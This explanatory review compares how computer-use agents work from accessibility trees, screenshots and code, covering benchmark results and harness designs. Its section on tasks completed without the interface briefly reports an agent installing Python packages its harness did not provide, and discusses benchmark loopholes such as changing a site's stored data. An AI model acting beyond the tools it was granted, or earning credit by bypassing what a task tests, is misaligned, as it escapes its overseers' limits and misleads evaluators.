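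This test is limited because the general vision model inside UGround may have seen desktop screenshots before Gou and colleagues trained it, and because ScreenSpot has only about 200 examples for each combination of platform and target type.

Agents that choose from a list of elements can also do worse on unfamiliar websites. On *Mind2Web*, GPT-4 chose the right element from a list of HTML candidates 46.4% of the time on familiar websites but 38.0% on new ones. With UGround, the figures were 45.1% and 44.7%. A likely cause of the larger drop is that the small model that shortens the list was trained on the familiar websites, so it may discard the right element on new ones.

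### Professional programs

Professional software was a harder test. The table shows the hit accuracy that Li and colleagues reported on ScreenSpot-Pro for two grounding models from 2024. The ReGround method crops the screenshot around a first guess and tries again.

| Type of software | UGround | OS-Atlas-7B | OS-Atlas-7B with ReGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 27.0% | 27.4% | 59.1% |
| Scientific | 19.3% | 24.4% | 37.8% |
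| Creative | 17.0% | 17.9% | 38.1% |
| Programming | 14.7% | 17.7% | 37.5% |
| Computer-aided design (CAD) and engineering | 11.1% | 10.3% | 33.3% |
| Operating systems | 9.7% | 16.8% | 37.8% |

Both models did best on office programs, which resemble the software in ordinary training data. Li and colleagues point out that icons in professional software have special meanings that rarely appear on the web, and that many programs are designed for users who already know these meanings.

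Unfamiliarity explains only part of the low scores. Everyone uses an operating system, yet UGround scored lowest there and hit none of the icons. The targets' small size also lowered every score. Zooming in removes much of that difficulty. It more than doubled OS-Atlas-7B's score on office programs, but the model still hit only 33.3% of the CAD targets. With ReGround, the model hit 55.7% of all text targets and 15.1% of icons.

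Newer models have closed most of this gap. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports that GUI-Owl-1.5-32B hit 72.9% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets, and 80.3% with a crop. This shows that coordinates can work in professional software, but it is weaker evidence that the skill carries over to unfamiliar software, because developers have also broadened the training data. For example, the dataset that Xie and colleagues built to train GroundGUI covers desktop, web and phone screens from 0.1 to 8.3 million pixels (a full 4K display). A model trained on CAD screens may do well on them without being any better at unfamiliar programs.

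Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart. *PointerBench* (2026), a test of fine-grained pointing, generated new professional interfaces to reduce overlap with existing data, but could not rule out that closed models had trained on something similar.

### Other languages

*macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) tested six agents on Mac tasks in five languages, changing the language of both the user's request and the system. Of the 30 applications, 28 exist only on macOS. The agents completed an average of 19.3% of the tasks in English, 17.7% in Russian, 17.2% in Chinese, 15.8% in Japanese and 13.7% in Arabic. The drop from English to Arabic is 5.6 percentage points, or 28.8% of the English score.

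Arabic reads from right to left, and macOS mirrors its layout to match. Anthropic's agent sometimes clicked where a control would have been in the English layout, evidently because it had learned something about where controls usually are. Mirroring would not affect an identifier, though the model would still have to read the control's name in Arabic.

Individual agents varied a good deal around these averages. Anthropic's agent fell from 44.4% in English to 31.6% in Arabic. OpenAI's did better in Russian (39.2%) than in English (33.3%), a difference of about ten tasks out of 171. The six agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may handle languages more evenly.

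Whole tasks also test planning, so pointing doesn't account for all of the drop. *MPR-GUI* (2025) compares closely matched interfaces in six languages and finds that the gap between English and the other languages is clearest on questions that require reasoning. In the macOS tests, pointing was not the main problem for ShowUI, a small open model, even in English. It could locate basic controls but tried to open Settings by scrolling the mouse wheel on the desktop, and it completed 1.2% of the English tasks.

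The language of a request can affect how accurately an agent locates its target. Li and colleagues translated the ScreenSpot-Pro instructions into Chinese but kept the same screenshots. UGround's accuracy fell from 16.4% to 7.7%, while OS-Atlas-7B's fell only from 18.9% to 16.8%. An agent with a separate planner could avoid some of this loss by having the planner write its descriptions in English.

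### Unfamiliar displays

There is less evidence about different display sizes, because many tests use only one. *PointerBench* gives every model a 1024-by-768-pixel image and states that it does not measure how well models perform at other resolutions.

*GlassGround* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) went much further by testing whether models could find targets on a phone seen through a wearable camera. This matters for an assistant in smart glasses, which may have access to neither the phone's tree nor its screenshots. The researchers displayed 536 saved screens on the phones they came from and photographed them with four head-worn devices in four kinds of lighting. The 3,250 targets and their instructions stayed the same, so only the view changed.

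Ten open models hit an average of 94.8% of the targets in the original screenshots and 48.5% in the photographs. To find out why, the researchers altered the screenshots step by step. Shrinking them so that the targets were as small as in the photographs lowered accuracy to 85.4%. Tilting them to match the camera's angle and adding the real background lowered it further, to 77.7%. The remaining 29.2 points, nearly two-thirds of the total loss, appeared only with real photographs. Blur, reflections and lost detail may be responsible, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

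Accuracy on screenshots poorly predicted accuracy on photographs. Qwen3.8-27B ranked last of the ten models on screenshots but first on photographs, while Muse Glimmer-30B ranked second on screenshots and last on photographs. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the researchers tested on a smaller sample, kept more of its accuracy than any open model, falling from 97.2% to 70.3%.

Straightening the image of the phone before giving it to the model recovered some of the lost skill, raising the open models' average accuracy to 63.0%. Training UI-Venus-2-9B on matched pairs of screenshots and photographs raised its accuracy from 55.1% to 64.5%. The training screens all came from Android, but accuracy improved almost as much on iPhone screens and with two cameras not used in training. Skill can therefore transfer well between cameras even though it transfers poorly from screenshots to photographs. The test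 covers only single clicks on phone screens, so it gives no direct evidence about laptops or whole tasks.

### One kind of input for six platforms

Shen and colleagues made screenshots the main input in *OS-Omni* because every platform can supply them, while the quality of trees varies. If an agent given trees as input did better on Windows than on iOS, the cause could be the agent or the trees. *OS-Omni* keeps trees as an option for diagnosing failures and for separate experiments.

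This is a good reason for a benchmark to use screenshots, but it does not show that agents work better with them. The main results include no comparison with trees. They do show how differently agents perform when the type of input is always the same:

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6-Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
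| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |

People did about equally well on every platform, while Gemini completed 46 of the 48 Linux tasks and 9 of the 48 iOS tasks. More exposure to Linux may explain some of this gap, since *OSWORLD* and much of the research that followed it used Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks also differ between platforms, and many failures involved saving work or keeping track of information. A pixel-based agent that beats people on one platform can be far behind them on another.

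### Software with good descriptions

Many programs do have usable trees. A browser automatically builds the accessibility tree from the page's DOM, and *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026) explains that standard HTML elements with correct accessibility labels produce an accurate one. Standard desktop controls work similarly. If a developer puts the text "Print" on a standard system button, the tree normally gets a button named "Print" with no extra work.

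Critics of trees often cite the yearly check of a million home pages by the accessibility organisation WebAIM. According to *this still not for everyone*, the 2026 check found errors on 95.9% of the pages, with an average of 56.1 per page. But a page counts as faulty if it has a single error, and one of the six most common errors is low-contrast text, which doesn't affect the tree and may make a screenshot harder to read. Two others, missing labels and empty buttons, do force an agent to guess what an element is for.

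The controls that people use may be better described than the rest. In AndroidControl, 70% of the tappable graphics that people touched during tasks had a description, compared with 61% of the others on the same screens. This may be why trees worked about as well as screenshots on AndroidWorld, a test with 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. With GPT-4 as the planner, an agent that chose from a text list of elements completed 30.6% of the tasks, and one that used UGround on screenshots completed 31.0%.

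A good description in the accessibility tree can also help a model use unfamiliar software. A language model that has never seen Outlook's icon of two cartoon people can still understand a button named "Contacts". Pointing models lacked this kind of help with the icons in professional software.

*MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) proposes converting every platform's accessibility tree into one format, which agents would read through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Some developers have turned to pixels because access to the trees is slow and inconsistent. A common format would help with the inconsistency but not with missing names.

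The better choice therefore depends on the software. On a tax form made of standard HTML fields, an agent that has never seen the website can read each field's name from the tree and select the field by its identifier. In a CAD program on a remote desktop, the agent has to work from the screenshot, and whether it succeeds depends on whether it can recognise the tools.

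## Giving one agent both elements and coordinates

A harness can give a model an accessibility tree along with the screenshot and let it click by identifier or by coordinate. In 2024, the tree made up for models' poor accuracy at clicking by coordinate. Its benefit is less obvious for a model like GPT-6.1-Sol, which hit 96 of 100 sampled targets on ScreenSpot-Pro from a screenshot alone.

### Four kinds of input in 2024

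*OSWORLD*, by Xie and colleagues, tested models with different views of the same screens. The table shows the percentage of the 369 tasks that some of these models completed. GPT-4 read only text, so the table pairs its result with those of GPT-4V, which could also read images.

| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4V | 12.24 | 5.26 | 12.17 | 11.77 |
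| GPT-4o | 11.36 | 5.03 | 11.21 | 4.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81 | 5.40 | 5.10 | 7.79 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 2.42 | 4.41 | 6.72 |

Adding the tree to the screenshot more than doubled the scores of GPT-4V and GPT-4o. GPT-4o did no better with both than with the tree alone, so the text evidently gave it almost everything it could use. The tree didn't improve Gemini's score, but the scores were low, and a difference of one percentage point is only about four tasks.

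Xie and colleagues still expected screenshots alone to work best in the long run, because trees can be missing or very long and agents that use only images might generalise better.

### Screenshots alone in 2026

Part of that prediction has come true. In July 2025, the *OSWORLD* team released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed faulty tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August 7, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. Both worked without a tree or a separate tool for running code. People completed 72.36% of the original, uncorrected tasks, but they had not used the software before.

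Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also act by writing code, has the highest score on the leaderboard, 90.2%. It did not use a tree either. The only results above 35% that involved a tree came from AutoGLM-OS-9B, a small model. It scored 47.3% with the tree, and a later version scored 48.0% without it.

A model can therefore do very well on these tasks without elements. But the leaderboard has no result for Claude Fable 5 with a tree, so we can't tell from it whether a tree would have helped. Finding out would require testing the same model on the same tasks with and without a tree.

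### Seven models on the same tasks

Ruban SK (2026), in *How Should an LLM See a Computer?*, describes such a comparison. It used 172 *OSWORLD* tasks and seven OpenAI models, with one attempt per task, at most 50 steps and low reasoning effort. The agent had three set-ups:

1. It received screenshots and clicked by coordinate.
2. It also received the accessibility tree, but still clicked by coordinate.
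3. It received both and could click an element by its identifier.

The models differed enormously in the first set-up:

| Model | Released | Score from screenshots alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | 59.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 83.8% |

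Adding the tree and clicks by identifier more than doubled the weaker models' scores but barely changed the strongest model's. This fits the idea that elements mainly compensate for poor pointing. But doubling a score of 5.4% gives only 10.8%, so a weak model with the tree was still not a good agent. Most of the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol must come from other skills, or from pointing problems that the tree doesn't solve.

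Some weak models are recent, such as GPT-5.4 nano, a small model from 2026. Developers who choose a small model to save money may still have good reason to give it a tree.

The result for GPT-6.1 Sol is harder to interpret because the model had little room to improve. It was 16.2 points short of a perfect score, and the research group Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of *OSWORLD* tasks. If the 172 tasks contain a similar share, even a very useful tree could have added only about six points. A single attempt at each of the 172 tasks is also too little data to reliably detect a gain of two or three points.

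Ruban SK works for Greptile, which sells AI code review tools, including a testing agent called TREX. Greptile used the results to decide how TREX should view the screen, so it had a practical reason to get them right, but the article also promotes its product.

### How Hybrid Computer Use works

A harness can let an agent act on elements directly, as well as show it an element tree beside a screenshot. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities that lets one agent choose, at each step, whether to run code, act on elements through the accessibility interface, or take screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard.

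Suppose that an agent has to turn on backup copies in a program's settings. With the accessibility tools, the work could go as follows:

1. The agent asks for the window's tree. The software removes wrappers that only affect layout, condenses repeated text and returns a short list, in which the checkbox might be r12 and the OK button r15.
2. The agent sends one batch of instructions: press r12, wait until the checkbox is ticked, press r15, and wait until the dialog closes.
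3. Before each press, the software finds the live element and checks that it is still the one the agent chose. If the element is missing or something has replaced it, the software refuses the action. It does not look for another element with a similar name.
4. The software reports what happened and lists what has changed in the tree, so the agent may not need to look at the screen again.

An agent that clicks one point at a time would normally take a screenshot, click the checkbox, take another screenshot, click OK and take a third. Each screenshot requires another call to the model.

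The waiting steps matter because accessibility interfaces often confirm only that they delivered an action. A program may accept a press on a checkbox without ticking it. If the tick doesn't appear in time, the software stops the batch before it presses OK and reports how far it got.

Before each click by coordinate, the software compares the desktop with its state at the last screenshot, including the desktop's size, which windows are visible, their order and which one is active. If something has changed, it blocks the click and sends a new screenshot. This check would catch a dialog that opens over the target, but it would probably miss an advertisement that loads inside a web page, as on the Forbes homepage, because the windows stay the same.

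An agent that combines methods needs these checks more. A press through the accessibility interface can open a dialog that makes an earlier screenshot out of date, and a mouse click can remove an element the agent was about to use.

### Removing one channel at a time

Wang and colleagues removed the interface's parts one by one to find out which mattered, and ran GPT-5.4 on 361 *OSWORLD* tasks three times for each version. They also tested Cua Driver, an open-source interface that likewise offers elements, coordinates and code.

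| Version | Score | Steps per task | Input tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete interface | 65.59% | 28.6 | 0.94 million | 351 seconds |
| Without the visual channel | 66.08% | 32.2 | 0.91 million | 352 seconds |
| Without the accessibility channel | 62.79% | 33.3 | 1.05 million | 402 seconds |
| Without the written guide | 64.00% | 33.5 | 0.96 million | 386 seconds |
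| Cua Driver | 62.30% | 40.7 | 2.18 million | 501 seconds |

Removing the accessibility channel lowered the score by 2.8 points, or about ten tasks. The agent scored higher with the complete interface in all three runs, by 2.4 to 3.4 points, so the difference is probably real. But an agent with only code, screenshots and a mouse did nearly as well.

The average score was half a point higher without screenshots, but this doesn't mean that screenshots hurt performance, because the version without them scored between 64.70% and 67.92% and beat the complete interface in only one of the three runs. The agent also needed 12% more steps without screenshots, perhaps because it had to gather information from the tree that it could have seen in one image.

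GPT-5.4 could do without the visual channel partly because many *OSWORLD* tasks use programs such as LibreOffice, where the agent can work through the accessibility tree or edit the file with code. Without the visual channel, the agent would be nearly helpless on a remote desktop that exposes only an image.

A model can choose the right element and still fail because it doesn't know how to write the tool call. The written guide, which explains how to call the tools and recover from errors, reduced the share of desktop calls that the software rejected as malformed from 17.37% to 1.36%. Without it, the agent often retried a malformed call on the same tool with different arguments.

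Wang and colleagues later refined the tools and the guide, which raised GPT-5.4's score to 70.13%. This gain of more than four points is larger than the gain from the accessibility channel. They made the changes after running these tasks, so some of the improvement may be specific to *OSWORLD*. But the refined version also scored higher than Cua Driver on Windows Agent Arena, 80.86% to 71.89%.

### What models do when they can choose

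The comparison with Cua Driver covered four models, each in a different coding agent and with its own reasoning setting, so the table is more useful for comparing interfaces than models. The last column covers only desktop calls (calls to the accessibility and visual tools) and leaves out code.

| Model | Cua Driver | Hybrid Computer Use | Desktop calls through accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.30% | 65.59% | 80% |
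| Grok 4.7 | 67.90% | 74.71% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.67% | 67.57% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.68% | 71.62% | 6% |

Every model did better with Hybrid Computer Use. Claude gained about three points, but little of that gain can have come from elements, because it sent 94% of its desktop calls through the visual channel. Claude mostly benefited from a better way to use screenshots and the mouse. It combined several actions in 58% of the calls where it acted on the desktop, compared with 11 to 21% for the other models. It also used the desktop tools on more tasks than it did with Cua Driver, and its score rose on those tasks.

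Gemini gained the most, and for a different reason. The tests allowed 100 steps per task, and Gemini ran out of steps on 148 tasks with Cua Driver but only 93 with Hybrid Computer Use. Most of its gain came from tasks where it had run out of steps with Cua Driver. A higher limit might have reduced this gain.

On about 30% of the tasks where they used the visual tools, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok each used them only to take screenshots and carried out desktop actions through the accessibility interface. In one task in the image editor GIMP, GPT-5.4 typed "Square" into a field, but the accessibility tree did not show the new value. The model took a screenshot, saw that the text was there, and pressed OK using the button's reference in the tree. With only the tree, the model would not have known whether the typing had worked.

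The models also responded differently to errors. After a failed desktop call, GPT-5.4 switched channels 37% of the time, while Claude did so once in 55 cases. An agent with both kinds of reference has a fallback, but a model like Claude may not use it without explicit instructions.

### A fixed order of preference

Instead of leaving the choice to the model, a harness can rank the available references. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *TACTILE*, describe a set of tools that does this, mainly for macOS. Tactile prefers them in the following order:

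1. It uses the accessibility tree where the tree describes the target, and triggers the control's own press action if there is one.
2. If the tree is not good enough but the target has visible text, it finds the text on the screen and clicks its centre.
3. For everything else, such as canvases and icons without names, it relies on the model to work from the screenshot.

The software merges evidence when two sources seem to describe the same thing. If the recognised text "Send" overlaps a button in the tree, for example, the agent receives one candidate with both labels. In the video editor CapCut, the tree covers menus, dialogs and the import and export controls, but the agent has to work visually on the timeline and the handles for trimming clips.

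Liu and colleagues tested Tactile with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on tasks in the style of macOSWorld. They separated tasks where the key controls had useful accessibility information from those where it was missing or unreliable.

| Tasks | Codex | Codex with Tactile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-described controls | 45.22% | 55.26% | 10.04 points |
| Poorly described controls | 27.78% | 33.33% | 5.55 points |
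| All | 41.06% | 50.00% | 8.94 points |

The gain was larger where the tree was better, which makes sense. But the percentages for the smaller group would fit an increase from 10 completed tasks to 12, which suggests that the group had only about 36 tasks. That is too few to show that Tactile helps with poorly described controls, or to say how much less it helps there.

Liu and colleagues also report gains for four agents on 96 tasks, from 2 points for Goose to more than 11 for Codex. These figures overstate the benefit. For each task, the score "with Tactile" is the best result from three settings, one of which did not use Tactile. An agent could never score lower this way, and it would usually score higher even if the tools were useless, because it had three chances instead of one.

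No experiment directly compares Tactile's fixed order with the free choice in Hybrid Computer Use. A fixed order should help a model that would otherwise guess at coordinates when a good identifier is available, but it may hinder a model that already points well. Claude Opus 5.5's strong results with the visual channel are a reason to be careful about forcing every model to start with the tree.

### Tools that already combine the two

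Some widely used products already give agents both kinds of reference. Ruban SK writes that Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can each give the model a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and let it click by position or by naming an element. For browsers, Microsoft's Playwright MCP provides snapshots of the accessibility tree with a reference for each target.

Cua Driver, which trycua publishes on GitHub, can add the same abilities to an existing agent. By default, it returns the tree and a screenshot together, so the model can use the image if the tree is missing something. It tells the agent to get fresh element numbers before acting. Checking whether an action had the intended effect takes a separate call, which helps explain why GPT-5.4 needed more steps with it than with Hybrid Computer Use.

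Cua Driver prefers to act on elements because it tries to work in the background, so that a person can keep using the same computer. An ordinary mouse click normally goes to whatever window is in front, but a program can often carry out a press action on an element without coming to the front. Elements would therefore help even a model that never missed a target.

Hybrid Computer Use will bring a window forward and take over the mouse if that is the more reliable way to complete an action. This is reasonable on a virtual machine that only the agent uses, but it could be annoying on someone's own laptop.

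### Time and money

Elements can also make an agent faster and cheaper to run, even when they barely change its success rate. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that calls to the model for planning and reflection took up most of an agent's time. A late step in a task could take three times as long as an early one, and even the highest-scoring agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

This makes the last steps of a task the slowest. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the time per step rises steadily from 10 seconds to 30, for a total of 10 minutes. If a better interface lets the agent finish in 22 steps, the task takes 27% fewer steps and about 37% less time.

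With GPT-5.4, Hybrid Computer Use cut the time per task by 30% and input tokens by 57% compared with Cua Driver. The savings in money are less certain because the paper lists the average cost of these runs as $2.52 per task in one table and about $0.50 in another. The relative savings in the two tables are closer, at 55% and 49%.

Longer tasks make cost more important. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. When the test came out in June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 working from screenshots, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks at about $72 per attempt.

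The table compares that result with newer ones that Wang and colleagues collected by September or produced themselves. The last column shows the average cost per fully completed task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

| System and model | Fully completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | $351 |
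| Ordinary loop, Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | $28.43 | $90 |
| Hybrid Computer Use, Claude Opus 5 | 35.2% | $22.67 | $64 |
| Cua Driver, GPT-6 Astra | 31.5% | $10.05 | $32 |
| Hybrid Computer Use, GPT-6 Astra | 32.4% | $10.03 | $31 |
| *StateAct*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.9% | $7.80 | $29 |

Hybrid Computer Use with Claude Opus 5 completed about four more tasks than the same model in an ordinary loop, at 20% lower cost per attempt. The interface also gave the model code tools, so the improvement can't all be due to elements, and most of it probably isn't if Claude Opus 5 chooses the visual channel as often as Opus 5.5 does.

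With GPT-6 Astra, Hybrid Computer Use and Cua Driver cost the same, and the number of tasks they completed differed by one. Hybrid Computer Use earned more partial credit on average (72.37% compared with 68.82%) and took 38 minutes per task instead of 48. OpenAI reports 72.6% partial credit for the same model in its own computer-use loop, but it used only some of the tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable.

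The largest difference in the table is between *StateAct* and the ordinary loop. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 on the June version of the tasks, but *StateAct* spent about a twelfth as much per completed task. The two may have used different settings, but *StateAct*, which rarely clicks anything, still saved far more by avoiding the interface than Hybrid Computer Use did by combining ways to operate it.

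### Tasks completed without the interface

This possibility complicates every score in this comparison, because an agent may do well on a test of "computer use" through skills unrelated to finding a button. Epoch AI reviewed the *OSWORLD* tasks and judged that about 15% need only a terminal, where the agent types commands. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and scripts.

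In one task, for instance, the agent must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but an agent can find out which file is open and change all the cells with a few lines of Python. It still gets full credit because the test checks only the finished file. Withholding code tools doesn't always stop an agent from using code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python spreadsheet packages even though its harness had no tool for running code.

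These shares are large enough to make the total score misleading. An agent that completed all of the 45% of tasks that need little or no clicking and half of the others would score 72.5%, about the same as people did in 2024. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the agent operated graphical programs as well as a person.

*WeaveBench* (2026) tested the extreme case by running *OSWORLD* with an agent that never sees the screen. The agent could use only commands and code, and controlled the browser through an automation interface. It did about as well as an agent with the same model that worked from screenshots, and averaged fewer turns than the screenshot agent's 29.0. An AI judge scored both agents in place of the test's own checks, so their scores can't be compared with those on the leaderboard. The comparison between the two agents still suggests that many of these tasks are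 a poor test of how well agents use either identifiers or coordinates.

Agents given the choice often use code. Qwen-UI-Agent can combine mouse actions with typed commands, and the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports that commands made up 40.7% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on *OSWorld 2.0*. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents mostly avoid the graphical interface. This fairly describes GPT-5.5, which spent 78% of its effort on *OSWorld 2.0* on code, files and direct calls to other software. It fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well, because that model divided its effort about equally between those methods and the graphical interface, at roughly 37% each.

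It is often fine for an agent to edit a file directly. A user who wants the blank cells filled has no reason to care whether the agent clicked on them. But a graphical program can show warnings and rules that are not in the file, and the agent may never see them. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 did well on tasks with structured interfaces and worse when important constraints appeared only in the visible workflow.

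Shortcuts also make it harder to tell what an agent can do. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a pop-up moves around a booking page. If an agent made the booking by changing the website's stored data, its score would not measure its ability to hit a moving target. The researchers checked for such loopholes before releasing the tasks. When they analysed how agents handled particular difficulties, they labelled a difficulty "untested" if the agent had bypassed it.

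Researchers have not settled whether agents should avoid graphical interfaces when they can. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that an agent whose only tool is a terminal got better results at lower cost than graphical and mixed interfaces on six tests, though the agent can still control the mouse and keyboard by running commands. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared a graphical interface with a text-command interface that offered the same operations. Gemini Flash models' scores on the two interfaces were within four points of each other, and the graphical version did better in two of the four competitions tested.

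These results are compatible. A terminal lets an agent do things it can't do with buttons, such as changing a thousand files at once or writing a new tool. When both interfaces offer only the same operations, the terminal loses that advantage, and a good model seems to perform about equally well with either.

Wang and colleagues wanted to compare ways of clicking on macOS, but agents could complete many tasks through scripts and so never used the tools being compared. They therefore selected 28 tasks in Clock, Safari, System Settings and Contacts that an agent could complete only through the graphical interface. GPT-5.4 completed 25 with Hybrid Computer Use and 24 with Cua Driver, but the average cost fell from $1.49 to $0.72. With Hybrid Computer Use, half of the model's tool calls went through the accessibility interface, about a fifth went through the visual tools, and the rest were commands.
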